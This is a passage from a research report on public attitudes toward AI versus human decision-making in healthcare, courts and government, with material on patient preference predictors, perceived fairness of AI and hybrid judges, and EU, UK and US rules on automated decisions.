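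Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reported the same 60 per cent from an earlier survey of 11,004 adults. IT-Online reported that 39 per cent were comfortable at that time. That leaves only about 1 per cent without an opinion, so the drop in comfort from 39 to 30 per cent may just mean that more people said they were unsure. An Ohio State University poll is better evidence of a decline. According to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026), the share of people open to AI as part of their care fell from 52 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent.

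A doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis might consider its opinion or simply follow it. Pew separated these cases in another question, asking whether people would accept AI for each of eight tasks on its own, with a final review by a human, or not at all. For translation, 52 per cent would accept AI with a review and 26 per cent on its own. About half or more would let AI analyse scans or explain test results if a human reviewed its work. For decisions on insurance claims, 46 per cent wanted no AI and 5 per cent would let it decide alone.

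Deciding insurance claims was the least popular of the eight tasks, though a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a refused claim. People may have been thinking about who would use the AI. At least half had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25 per cent for doctors.

Two smaller studies each asked their participants about both AI in general and AI making decisions. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* is a survey. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* questioned 21 members of councils through which patients and families advise healthcare providers.

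| Who answered | AI as part of healthcare | AI without a human |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, on translation (Yam and colleagues) | 78% open to it, with or without review | 26% open to it without review |
| Radiology survey | 64% in favour | 23% would trust a computer to make medical decisions |
| Advisory council members | Average agreement of 4.29 out of 5 that AI has a role | Average agreement of 1.38 out of 5 that AI may decide treatment alone |

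In all three, support for AI drops sharply once no human is involved. High approval in other surveys may therefore be weak evidence that patients would let AI decide, since a patient can want a hospital that uses AI and still expect a doctor to make the diagnosis. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, which surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries, found that 57.6 per cent had a generally positive view of AI in healthcare and 71.4 per cent preferred hospitals and clinics that used it.

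People are also less wary of AI when they use it themselves. In the June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of Americans used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and nearly everyone who used them for health information found it at least somewhat helpful. These users can ignore the answer, and their alternative may be a web search or a long wait for an appointment. But Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, found that 62.9 per cent would trust only a human to adjust their medicines.

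### Knowing about AI and having a say

In the same Pew survey, 53 per cent felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, while 33 per cent felt they had at least some (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Sixty-three per cent wanted more say, and 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had.

Many people don't know when doctors are using AI, so they could not exercise a choice about it even if they had one. Only 16 per cent said a provider had used it in their care, and 46 per cent were not sure. Some 72 per cent said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them when AI is used. About 81 per cent wanted to know if AI was making a diagnosis, and 56 per cent wanted to know even if it was only scheduling an appointment.

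People may want more say over the use of AI in their care without wanting to refuse it. The advisory council members strongly agreed that patients should know how providers use AI (4.48 out of 5), but they were close to neutral on whether patients needed a way to opt out (3.33). They were a small, highly educated group, so their answers are only weak evidence of what patients in general want. Pew's question does not distinguish between wanting a veto, a choice of doctor or just a conversation, which would place very different demands on a hospital.

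### The fear of being treated as an average case

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) attributed patients' reluctance to use medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the fear that AI will ignore what is unique about their case. In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment. Forty per cent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, and about a quarter when a computer would, though the researchers described both as equally accurate. People who considered themselves more unusual than others resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, or when the patient was someone else.

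If people worry that AI will overlook what is unique about them ("uniqueness neglect") but don't have the same worry for others, a hospital manager choosing a system for thousands of strangers may not share the objection each of them would have. Non-claimants misjudged benefit claimants in a similar way, though only slightly.

Later research is consistent with the idea of uniqueness neglect but mostly doesn't test it. In the hiring studies by Lavanchy and colleagues, people believed that an algorithm would miss what made them unique. In the radiology survey, 93 per cent said it was important to be treated as a person, but 64 per cent favoured AI in healthcare, so at least 57 per cent held both views (93 + 64 − 100). The wish for personal treatment is too widespread to explain by itself why some people reject AI and others don't. Uniqueness neglect is probably one of several causes of resistance.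 It may be weaker for chatbots, which respond to whatever details a patient types in, than for the systems people imagined in 2019.

### What doctors want

Doctors share some of this worry. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Benzinger and colleagues of how German anaesthetists and specialists in internal medicine felt about AI that predicts what patients would want. The doctors were hesitant overall, because they thought AI could not explain its decisions and might overlook the individual patient. They also saw advantages, including greater objectivity, less bias and time saved.

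Patients seem to want a similar division of work. In the radiology survey, 48 per cent thought AI should check doctors' judgement and 20 per cent disagreed. But the doctors and patients answered different questions about different systems, so they may agree only broadly. In Utz and colleagues' ventilator scenario, participants who imagined themselves as physicians were more open to an algorithm than those who imagined themselves as patients, but real doctors may trust their own judgement more.

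Few patients would support doctors who hoped to share responsibility with AI. In the radiology survey, 71 per cent thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9 per cent disagreed. Patients' attitudes to AI also depend on their doctor. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, which plans an experiment on facial surgery in Romania, cites research in which patients accepted AI more readily when a physician endorsed and explained it, and reacted badly when the physician and the AI disagreed. Surveys that ask patients about AI in the abstract miss the influence of the doctor, whose opinion may matter most to them.

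### When the patient cannot decide

In many countries, a relative who decides for a patient is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer.

Relatives often misjudge which treatments a patient would want. Researchers test this by describing a medical scenario to a healthy person, asking whether they would accept a treatment, and asking a relative to guess the answer. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) puts relatives' accuracy at 54 to 68 per cent, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Discussing treatment beforehand has not made relatives more accurate, and doctors are less accurate than relatives.

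Making these decisions is also distressing. In one study of intensive care, a third of the relatives who had to decide developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did about 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Part of the distress comes from not knowing what the patient would have wanted.

### How a patient preference predictor would work

In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler described a possible remedy called the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and record facts about each person such as age, gender, education and religion. They would then fit a statistical model of how these facts relate to the answers. When a patient could no longer decide, the doctor would enter the patient's details and get an estimate of how likely the patient was to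 want a particular treatment.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain went without oxygen when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. The predictor might predict that most young women with a similar background would not want the feeding to continue.

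Starke, Jox and colleagues built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and the models' accuracy reached 70.6 per cent.

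The best model was still wrong about nearly three people in ten. It would be right about fewer than three more patients in every hundred than relatives at the upper end of the range in other studies. A coin toss is also too easy a test. If 65 per cent of people wanted resuscitation (an invented figure), a doctor who assumed that everyone wanted it would be right 65 per cent of the time. The comparison with partners is more convincing, because the model and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. But resuscitation is a single, familiar question, and S's family face a much less familiar one.

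### Who should control the predictor

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. After hearing how a predictor would work, 21 supported it on condition that it made relatives' predictions more accurate, including some who gave it only five out of ten. According to the paper's abstract, the other five opposed it because they believed in deciding by the patient's best interests, but the detailed results give that reason for only two of them.

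Some supporters thought a predictor would give them a starting point or make them feel less alone. Others recommended it for other families but not their own, because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted. Their confidence may be misplaced, because relatives often guess wrong, but it protects them from distress. A more accurate predictor could improve the patient's treatment but make a confident relative doubt a decision they will have to live with.

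Of the 26 relatives, 24 thought they should decide whether and how to use the prediction. They wanted advice but did not want to delegate the decision. Five feared that hospitals might otherwise use predictions to deny patients expensive care.

Patients also support a predictor if it improves accuracy, according to an earlier survey that Howard and colleagues cite. Most patients care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their family stress, and Howard and colleagues infer that most would want doctors to use an accurate predictor even if their relatives objected. The conflict is therefore more about control than about AI. It is also less clear-cut because most patients want their relatives to make the decisions too, and none of the work that Howard and colleagues describe asked the same patients to choose between having their relatives decide and getting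 the treatment they would have chosen.

They suggest a compromise in which doctors would present the prediction and follow it unless the relative objected. This would spare an uncertain relative from choosing, while still letting a confident one refuse. But it might also make objecting harder. Critics discussed by Earp and colleagues worry that relatives who disagree with a predictor will feel they have to prove their case. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that they could decline to see the prediction. Being able to decline would protect relatives better than it would protect a patient who would have wanted the prediction used.

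Patients could settle part of the conflict in advance by writing down whether they want a predictor and who should have the final say. Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and relatives discuss this, and that patients who cannot agree with their relative consider choosing someone else. But most people never write instructions for their future care, which is the problem that led to predictors.

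### A predictor trained on the patient's own writing

A predictor based on demographic facts treats S as a typical young woman, which raises another form of the fear behind uniqueness neglect. Some philosophers object even if the prediction is right, because S would not have given her age and education as reasons for her choice. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor to meet this objection.

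Developers would start with a large language model, already trained on a vast amount of text, and train it further on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questionnaires about treatment. They could give medical material more influence by repeating it more often in training. The model might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding, even if most similar women would not. It would also estimate how sure she would have been and how much she would have wanted her family involved.

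Nobody had finished and formally tested such a system when Earp and colleagues returned to the proposal in 2026. They are encouraged by a study in which language models simulated 1,052 people after a two-hour interview with each. The models matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that accuracy of around 85 per cent would be much better than most relatives achieve, but the study's figure is adjusted for how consistently people answer, and the relatives' figures are not. If people repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time (again an invented figure), the models would be right about 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent of the time, no better than the most accurate relatives. The surveys also had little to do with treatment at the end of life.

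The choice of material for the predictor also matters, because people often post a flattering version of their lives on social media, and few would expect a joke about hospitals to influence whether they live. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude any material in advance, and they point out that people also try to make a good impression when discussing future care with doctors. For patients without relatives, even a predictor no better than a relative could be an improvement, because the alternative is a doctor who may never have met them.

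### Would it be the patient's decision?

Suppose the predictor is right that S would have chosen to continue the feeding. Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that continuing it is still not the same as respecting her autonomy, because she has not decided anything.

Annoni also thinks that treating a prediction as a form of autonomy would have unwelcome consequences. If acting on someone's presumed wishes were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a patient who was able to decide, on the grounds that the patient would probably have approved. Annoni does not oppose predictors. *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (Annoni, 2024) defends them for other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives.

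Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo example doesn't apply to S, because deceiving a patient who can decide overrides that patient's current choice, and S has none to override. They accept that she is not autonomous now, but argue that doctors can still respect the autonomy she once had by following the values she held then. On their view, respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and acting on S's own values respects her autonomy more than acting on someone else's idea of what is good for her. They add that Annoni's standard of explicit, specific consent would also rule out much of ordinary medicine, including emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

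The reply deals well with the placebo, but it doesn't refute Annoni's main distinction, since Earp and colleagues agree that a predictor would not reproduce an autonomous decision. The remaining dispute is partly about words, but it also affects who should decide whether to use a predictor. If the predictor's main purpose is to comfort relatives, it makes sense for them to decide. If its purpose is to respect the patient's former autonomy, the patient's earlier wishes about using it should come first, and the 24 relatives who claimed the authority to decide would be wrong.

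It is also unclear what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that the system should aim for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose differently. Their example is someone who would have refused drugs through a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. A relative might well discount that fear too. But a predictor that does this could recommend a treatment the patient would have refused, which makes it harder to present the result as the patient's own decision. It also makes accuracy harder to test, because the method Earp and colleagues recommend compares predictions with what people say they would choose.

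## Courts and the right to a human decision

In court, the judge is the decision-maker, and the people affected are the defendant, who cannot decline to be judged, or the two sides in a civil case. Researchers have mostly asked outside observers how fair an AI judge would be. Legislators have given people some rights over automated decisions, mainly those made by banks, employers and public agencies.

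### How fair an AI judge seems

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, a hearing before it would be only a formality. The law professor Anthony D'Amato was more optimistic, suggesting in 1977 that the law might seem more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work, because people suspect that judges cannot escape their own prejudices and privileged position.

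*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how the public sees AI judges. In September 2020, 1,710 US adults each read one of three stories about a man who lost his case. He failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera in arbitration, was refused bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm made the decision, and the stories described both as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

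| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Overall, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The story affected their ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. Participants thought it fairer for an algorithm to give John the maximum sentence than for a human to refuse him a refund, perhaps because they believed he deserved his money back. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly depended on the result.

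Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap was consistent across the three cases, even though one concerned $2,500 and another up to ten extra years in prison. The evidence for this is weak. The gap was more than 50% larger for the prison sentence than for the refund. This difference was not statistically significant, but each story had only about 550 readers, and the estimate is compatible with a gap for sentencing that is somewhat smaller than the gap for the refund or 0.65 points larger.

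### Hearings and understandable decisions

The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing. In a hearing before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this allowed the algorithm to assess his credibility and emotions. In some versions the decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered, and in others it was too complex to explain in simple terms.

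A second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. They rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points on average, and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30.

| Procedure | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
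| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Adding up the separate effects puts both at about 4.4. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

But human judges gained at least as much from the same improvements, so the gap did not narrow when both followed the same procedure. The improvements can offset the gap only where AI would give people something they don't get now, which could be true of minor disputes that a judge decides on paper because hearings cost too much. This evidence suggests that replacing hearings before a judge with hearings before AI would make courts seem less fair. That could make people less likely to obey the law, since research in legal psychology suggests that they obey it partly because they consider its procedures fair.

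Participants did not see a hearing before a machine as an empty ritual, although Fuller's argument might suggest they would. They were only outside observers, and a real defendant might care more about whether a person or a machine is listening.

### Why people prefer a human judge

In the second experiment, the researchers also looked for the source of the gap. Participants rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good opportunity to argue his case. Perceived accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the fairness gap and thoroughness for 27 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for understanding and 2 per cent for the opportunity to speak. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could close or reverse where algorithms prove more accurate than judges.

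One reason for caution is that participants rated fairness first, so some may have chosen their later answers to match. The calculation adjusts for trust in legal authorities but assumes that nothing else influenced both sets of ratings, which the researchers accept they cannot verify. Participants also doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading that it predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", so publishing better accuracy figures might not persuade them.

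Accuracy is also hard to define for a judge. *Judge AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat experiments in which professional judges and law students decided a simulated war crimes case. Legally irrelevant factors influenced the judges, while the students followed precedent. Under nearly identical conditions, GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges, much as the students had. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports the same pattern with other leading models. But following precedent closely may not make AI the better judge, since most people would not want a law student as their judge. People may want a judge who will depart from a rule when it leads to an unjust result.

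Litigants with strong and weak legal cases have opposing interests, as strong and weak job applicants do. Someone with the law on their side would do well to choose AI, while someone with only a sympathetic story might hope for a human, perhaps mistakenly. In another experiment with professional judges, which *Silicon Formalism* also repeats with GPT, neither the judges nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic party, although the judges paid little attention to the law.

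### A human with the final say

A court can also give its judges an algorithm's recommendation and leave the decision to them. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this hybrid in two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an experiment with 264 participants, who rated AI judges as less fair than human ones but saw little difference between human and hybrid decisions.

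Chen and colleagues warn that this allows "human-washing", in which nominal oversight leads people to accept a flawed automated process. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that reviewers may lack the time, context or skills to do more than "rubber stamp" automated decisions, and may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A court could therefore effectively delegate its decisions to AI and still seem fair to most of the public, so perceived legitimacy is a poor guide to whether its oversight is real.

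Other research suggests people are less easily reassured. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Black, Hispanic and White participants considered judges more legitimate and fair when the judges relied solely on their own expertise than when they used AI, whether partly or fully. The wording may explain some of the difference, since a judge who uses AI instead of their own expertise sounds less capable than one who supervises it by reviewing its recommendation.

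People can also see AI as useful in court without thinking it fairer. For example, someone might expect AI to clear a backlog of cases but still want a judge to decide their own case. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters.

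### Choosing who decides

*When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by Brookings, describes a survey that asked about 4,000 people which decision-maker they would choose for themselves, something fairness ratings don't show. The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch had each person consider one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or have to pay a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, gave them information about both, and let them switch.

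Overall, 52.2 per cent chose the algorithm.

| Situation | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the algorithm at first | 62% |
| Assigned to the human at first | 42% |
| Algorithm cheaper or more generous | 61% |
| Both equal on cost and benefit | 43% |
| Algorithm faster | 57% |
| Both equally fast | 48% |

The initial assignment changed people's choices by 20 percentage points, about as much as a better price did. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 per cent chose the more accurate one. People split almost evenly when the two were equally accurate, but 65 per cent chose the human when they knew nothing about either's accuracy. Unless they learn otherwise, many seem to assume that an algorithm makes more mistakes than a human. Whether the decision-maker would see private information made no significant difference.

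Bambauer and Risch conclude that people are more likely to want a human when the stakes are higher. In their survey, 56 per cent chose the human for the traffic fine and 56.4 per cent chose the algorithm for the gift card. But 58.4 per cent chose the algorithm for the bank loan, which usually matters much more than a gift card and often more than a fine. People may instead want a human when they are accused of breaking the law, since the traffic fine was the only one of the four decisions that involved a punishment or a court. The survey results fit both explanations, and none of the choices had real consequences.

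Opinion polls suggest stronger support for human decisions. In a Johns Hopkins University poll in June 2026, more than 70 per cent wanted a right to a human in several settings. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten US adults surveyed in July 2026 would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as parole, loans and hiring. These results are compatible with the Brookings survey. A person can choose an algorithm for their own loan because it is cheaper and still object to a system in which nobody can ask for a human.

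### European Union law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

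The organisation chooses whether to automate a decision. The person affected can refuse in advance only if the organisation needs their consent. Otherwise, they have to ask for human review after the decision is made.

The word "solely" creates a possible loophole, because an organisation can have an employee sign off every decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender might be unable to.

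In this report's terms, the court treated advice as delegation when the recipient relies heavily on it. Most participants in the hybrid court experiments were less strict and were satisfied by a minimal review.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal to replace the ban in Article 22 with a weaker rule. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change.

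The European Union's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to do so. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

The duties on oversight do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for systems used in areas such as these is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Even then, these provisions will not give the people affected a right to refuse the system or to choose who oversees it.

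Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human had the final say. But it entitles people only to an explanation, so they would have to use other laws to get the decision changed.

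It is unclear whether people can already use this right. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is not in the part of the Act that Cuatrecasas describes as postponed. But that part includes the rules that define high-risk systems, so a company could argue that none of its systems will legally be high-risk until December 2027 and that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation.

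### The UK's reform

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

Organisations in the UK can now automate most significant decisions without asking for consent. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The rules remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnicity. Organisations can fully automate those only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires it and there is a substantial public interest.

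A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define this in detail, but ministers can make regulations stating which cases qualify. They could use that power to stop organisations from counting approval given without review as a human decision, or to allow it.

The police can withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect loses the chance to argue their case but gets a human review without having to ask. That could protect some people better than the ordinary rule, which helps only those who know their rights and use them.

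It may matter whether people start with a human or have to request one. In the Brookings survey, most people kept the decision-maker they started with, even though they could switch immediately and before the decision. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm must read the notice, contact the lender and wait to get a human review. If few people in the UK ask for one, the rest aren't necessarily happy with automation. A right of review also may not make people more willing to accept AI in advance, as the promise of an appeal to a public servant had no significant effect on UK benefit claimants' willingness to accept it.

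### Two US rules

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge can consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing a defendant without violating the right to due process. The score must not determine the sentence, and judges must receive a written warning about its limitations. Defendants cannot refuse to have the score considered. A judge still decides the sentence, but how much this protects defendants depends on how carefully the judge thinks about the score.

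Illinois gives people a choice beforehand in one narrow area, video job interviews. Under its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, employers who want AI to analyse applicants' interviews must first notify the applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Employers may not use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses. But the Act does not guarantee these applicants an interview with a human, so they could lose their chance of the job by refusing.

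| Rule | Who chooses automation | Can the affected person refuse beforehand? | When a human is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation, within three exceptions | Only if it needs their consent | Usually afterwards, on request |
| EU AI Act, oversight duties (from December 2027) | The organisation | No | While the system is in use |
| UK, since February 2026 | The organisation | Usually not | Usually afterwards, on request |
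| Wisconsin, risk scores in sentencing | The court | No | The judge decides after seeing the score |
| Illinois, AI analysis of video interviews | The employer | Yes | No guarantee |

### Agreeing to an AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both parties have to agree to use it, so either can insist on a human. A human arbitrator also reviews the AI's draft decision before it becomes final.

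The people affected are also the ones who choose AI here, unlike under any of the laws above. But they may find it hard to agree once a dispute has begun. Suppose two companies disagree about a payment of $100,000 and both know who is in the right. A human arbitrator would reach the correct result 80 per cent of the time and AI 90 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) For the company in the right, the value of switching to AI would be

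$100,000 × (0.90 − 0.80) = $10,000.

The other company would lose the same amount on average, so it should agree only if AI would save it more than $10,000 in fees. Before a dispute arises, neither company knows whether it will be in the right. If each is equally likely to be, the expected gains and losses cancel out, and both benefit from any saving in fees. Companies therefore have good reason to agree in the contract whether AI will decide their disputes.

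Consumers often agree to arbitration in advance too, but on terms they had no part in writing. In the camera story, the purchase terms required John to take any dispute to arbitration, and he would have had to accept them to buy the camera. If a retailer's terms also specified an AI arbitrator, customers would formally have agreed to it, but might find out only when they tried to get a refund.

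## Government decisions and their legitimacy

A customer who dislikes the idea of an AI arbitrator can buy a camera elsewhere, but citizens cannot opt out of their government's budget or its choice of which streets the police patrol. Since no contract can justify these decisions, democracies usually justify them through elections, fair procedures and good results. People may feel that some of this justification is lost when officials hand decisions to AI.

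### The European Union's budget

In April 2019, the social scientists Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel to judge a way of dividing the EU's annual budget. One group read that politicians decided, as they do now. Another read that AI decided alone, and a third read that AI proposed a budget and politicians passed it. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending.

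Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy concerns who has a say, throughput legitimacy concerns how the decision is made, and output legitimacy concerns how good the result is. Participants rated statements about each on a five-point scale. For input, one statement was "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, one measure was whether they thought the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and the other was whether they accepted and agreed with the decision.

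| Measure | AI alone, compared with politicians | AI proposes and politicians pass, compared with politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| How the decision is made | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| Whether it achieves its goals | −0.22 | No significant difference |
| Whether people accept the decision | −0.35 | No significant difference |

Starke and Lünich had expected people to rate AI above politicians on results, but people rated it lower. Everyone saw the same budget, so the lower ratings must have come from who had made it. People seem to judge a result partly by its source, so producing good results may not be enough for AI to win them over.

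The politicians were not popular either, scoring only 1.90 out of 5 for giving people a say, but AI still compared badly with them. Participants may have reasoned that they could at least vote politicians out.

The hybrid process scored somewhat lower on who has a say, but the experiment detected no drop on the other measures. Participants knew that AI had done most of the work. They rated the hybrid process 4.16 out of 5 for how automated it was, close to the 4.52 for AI alone and far above the 2.11 for politicians. They were still satisfied with a vote by politicians at the end, much as people were satisfied with a judge's minimal review of an algorithm's recommendation.

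These participants were unpaid volunteers, more educated than the general population, and they were judging the idea of AI in 2019. The description also said that AI would deliver "optimal results" without explaining what it would optimise. A budget optimal for farmers may not be optimal for scientists, so participants had good reason to think they had no say.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) repeated the comparison between politicians and a hybrid process with a more concrete decision, where to build wind turbines in Germany. The results were similar. The 1,205 participants thought the human process gave people slightly more of a say, but their ratings of the procedure and the result did not detectably differ between the two processes. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, did not significantly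 change their view of AI's role.

Wind turbines also show why a national sample can mislead. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted wind farms on land in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. The few people who live near a wind farm have to put up with the noise and the view, though the whole country gets the electricity. A study of German citizens in general mostly records the opinions of people who will never live near the site AI recommends.

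### Oversight and errors

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin tested how far a good process can make up for bad results. They recruited 599 people in the US from an online platform, and each read 30 short descriptions of government decisions about which potholes to fix, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, which health services to give patients, and whom to release on parole. About half of the participants read about decisions by people and the rest about decisions by a computer program. Between 10 and 50 per cent of the decisions were wrong. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

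| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, with a professional overseeing it | 8.9 |
| Algorithm, with citizens notified | −3.9 |
| Algorithm, with neither | −26.4 |
| People | −8.7 |

An algorithm with an overseer therefore seemed more legitimate than people deciding without a machine. But the comparison is uneven, because the descriptions of human decisions did not mention oversight. Human officials might well have been rated higher with an overseer too, as human judges were when they held a hearing. Across its three versions, the algorithm averaged about −7, close to the human score.

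Errors cost the algorithm 10.8 points for every additional 10 per cent of decisions that were wrong. Having an overseer instead of neither safeguard was worth about 34 points. By these estimates, participants would consider an algorithm that was wrong 40 per cent of the time, but had an overseer, slightly more legitimate than an unsupervised one that was wrong 10 per cent of the time:

34.1 − (3 × 10.8) = +1.7.

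Taken literally, the results are alarming, because an agency could gain more approval by hiring an overseer than by preventing three wrong decisions in every ten. Participants may have assumed that the overseer would catch errors, even though the descriptions gave the same error rates with or without one. They spent only about 20 seconds on each description, which may explain why a rise in errors reduced legitimacy about as much for decisions about potholes as for decisions about parole.

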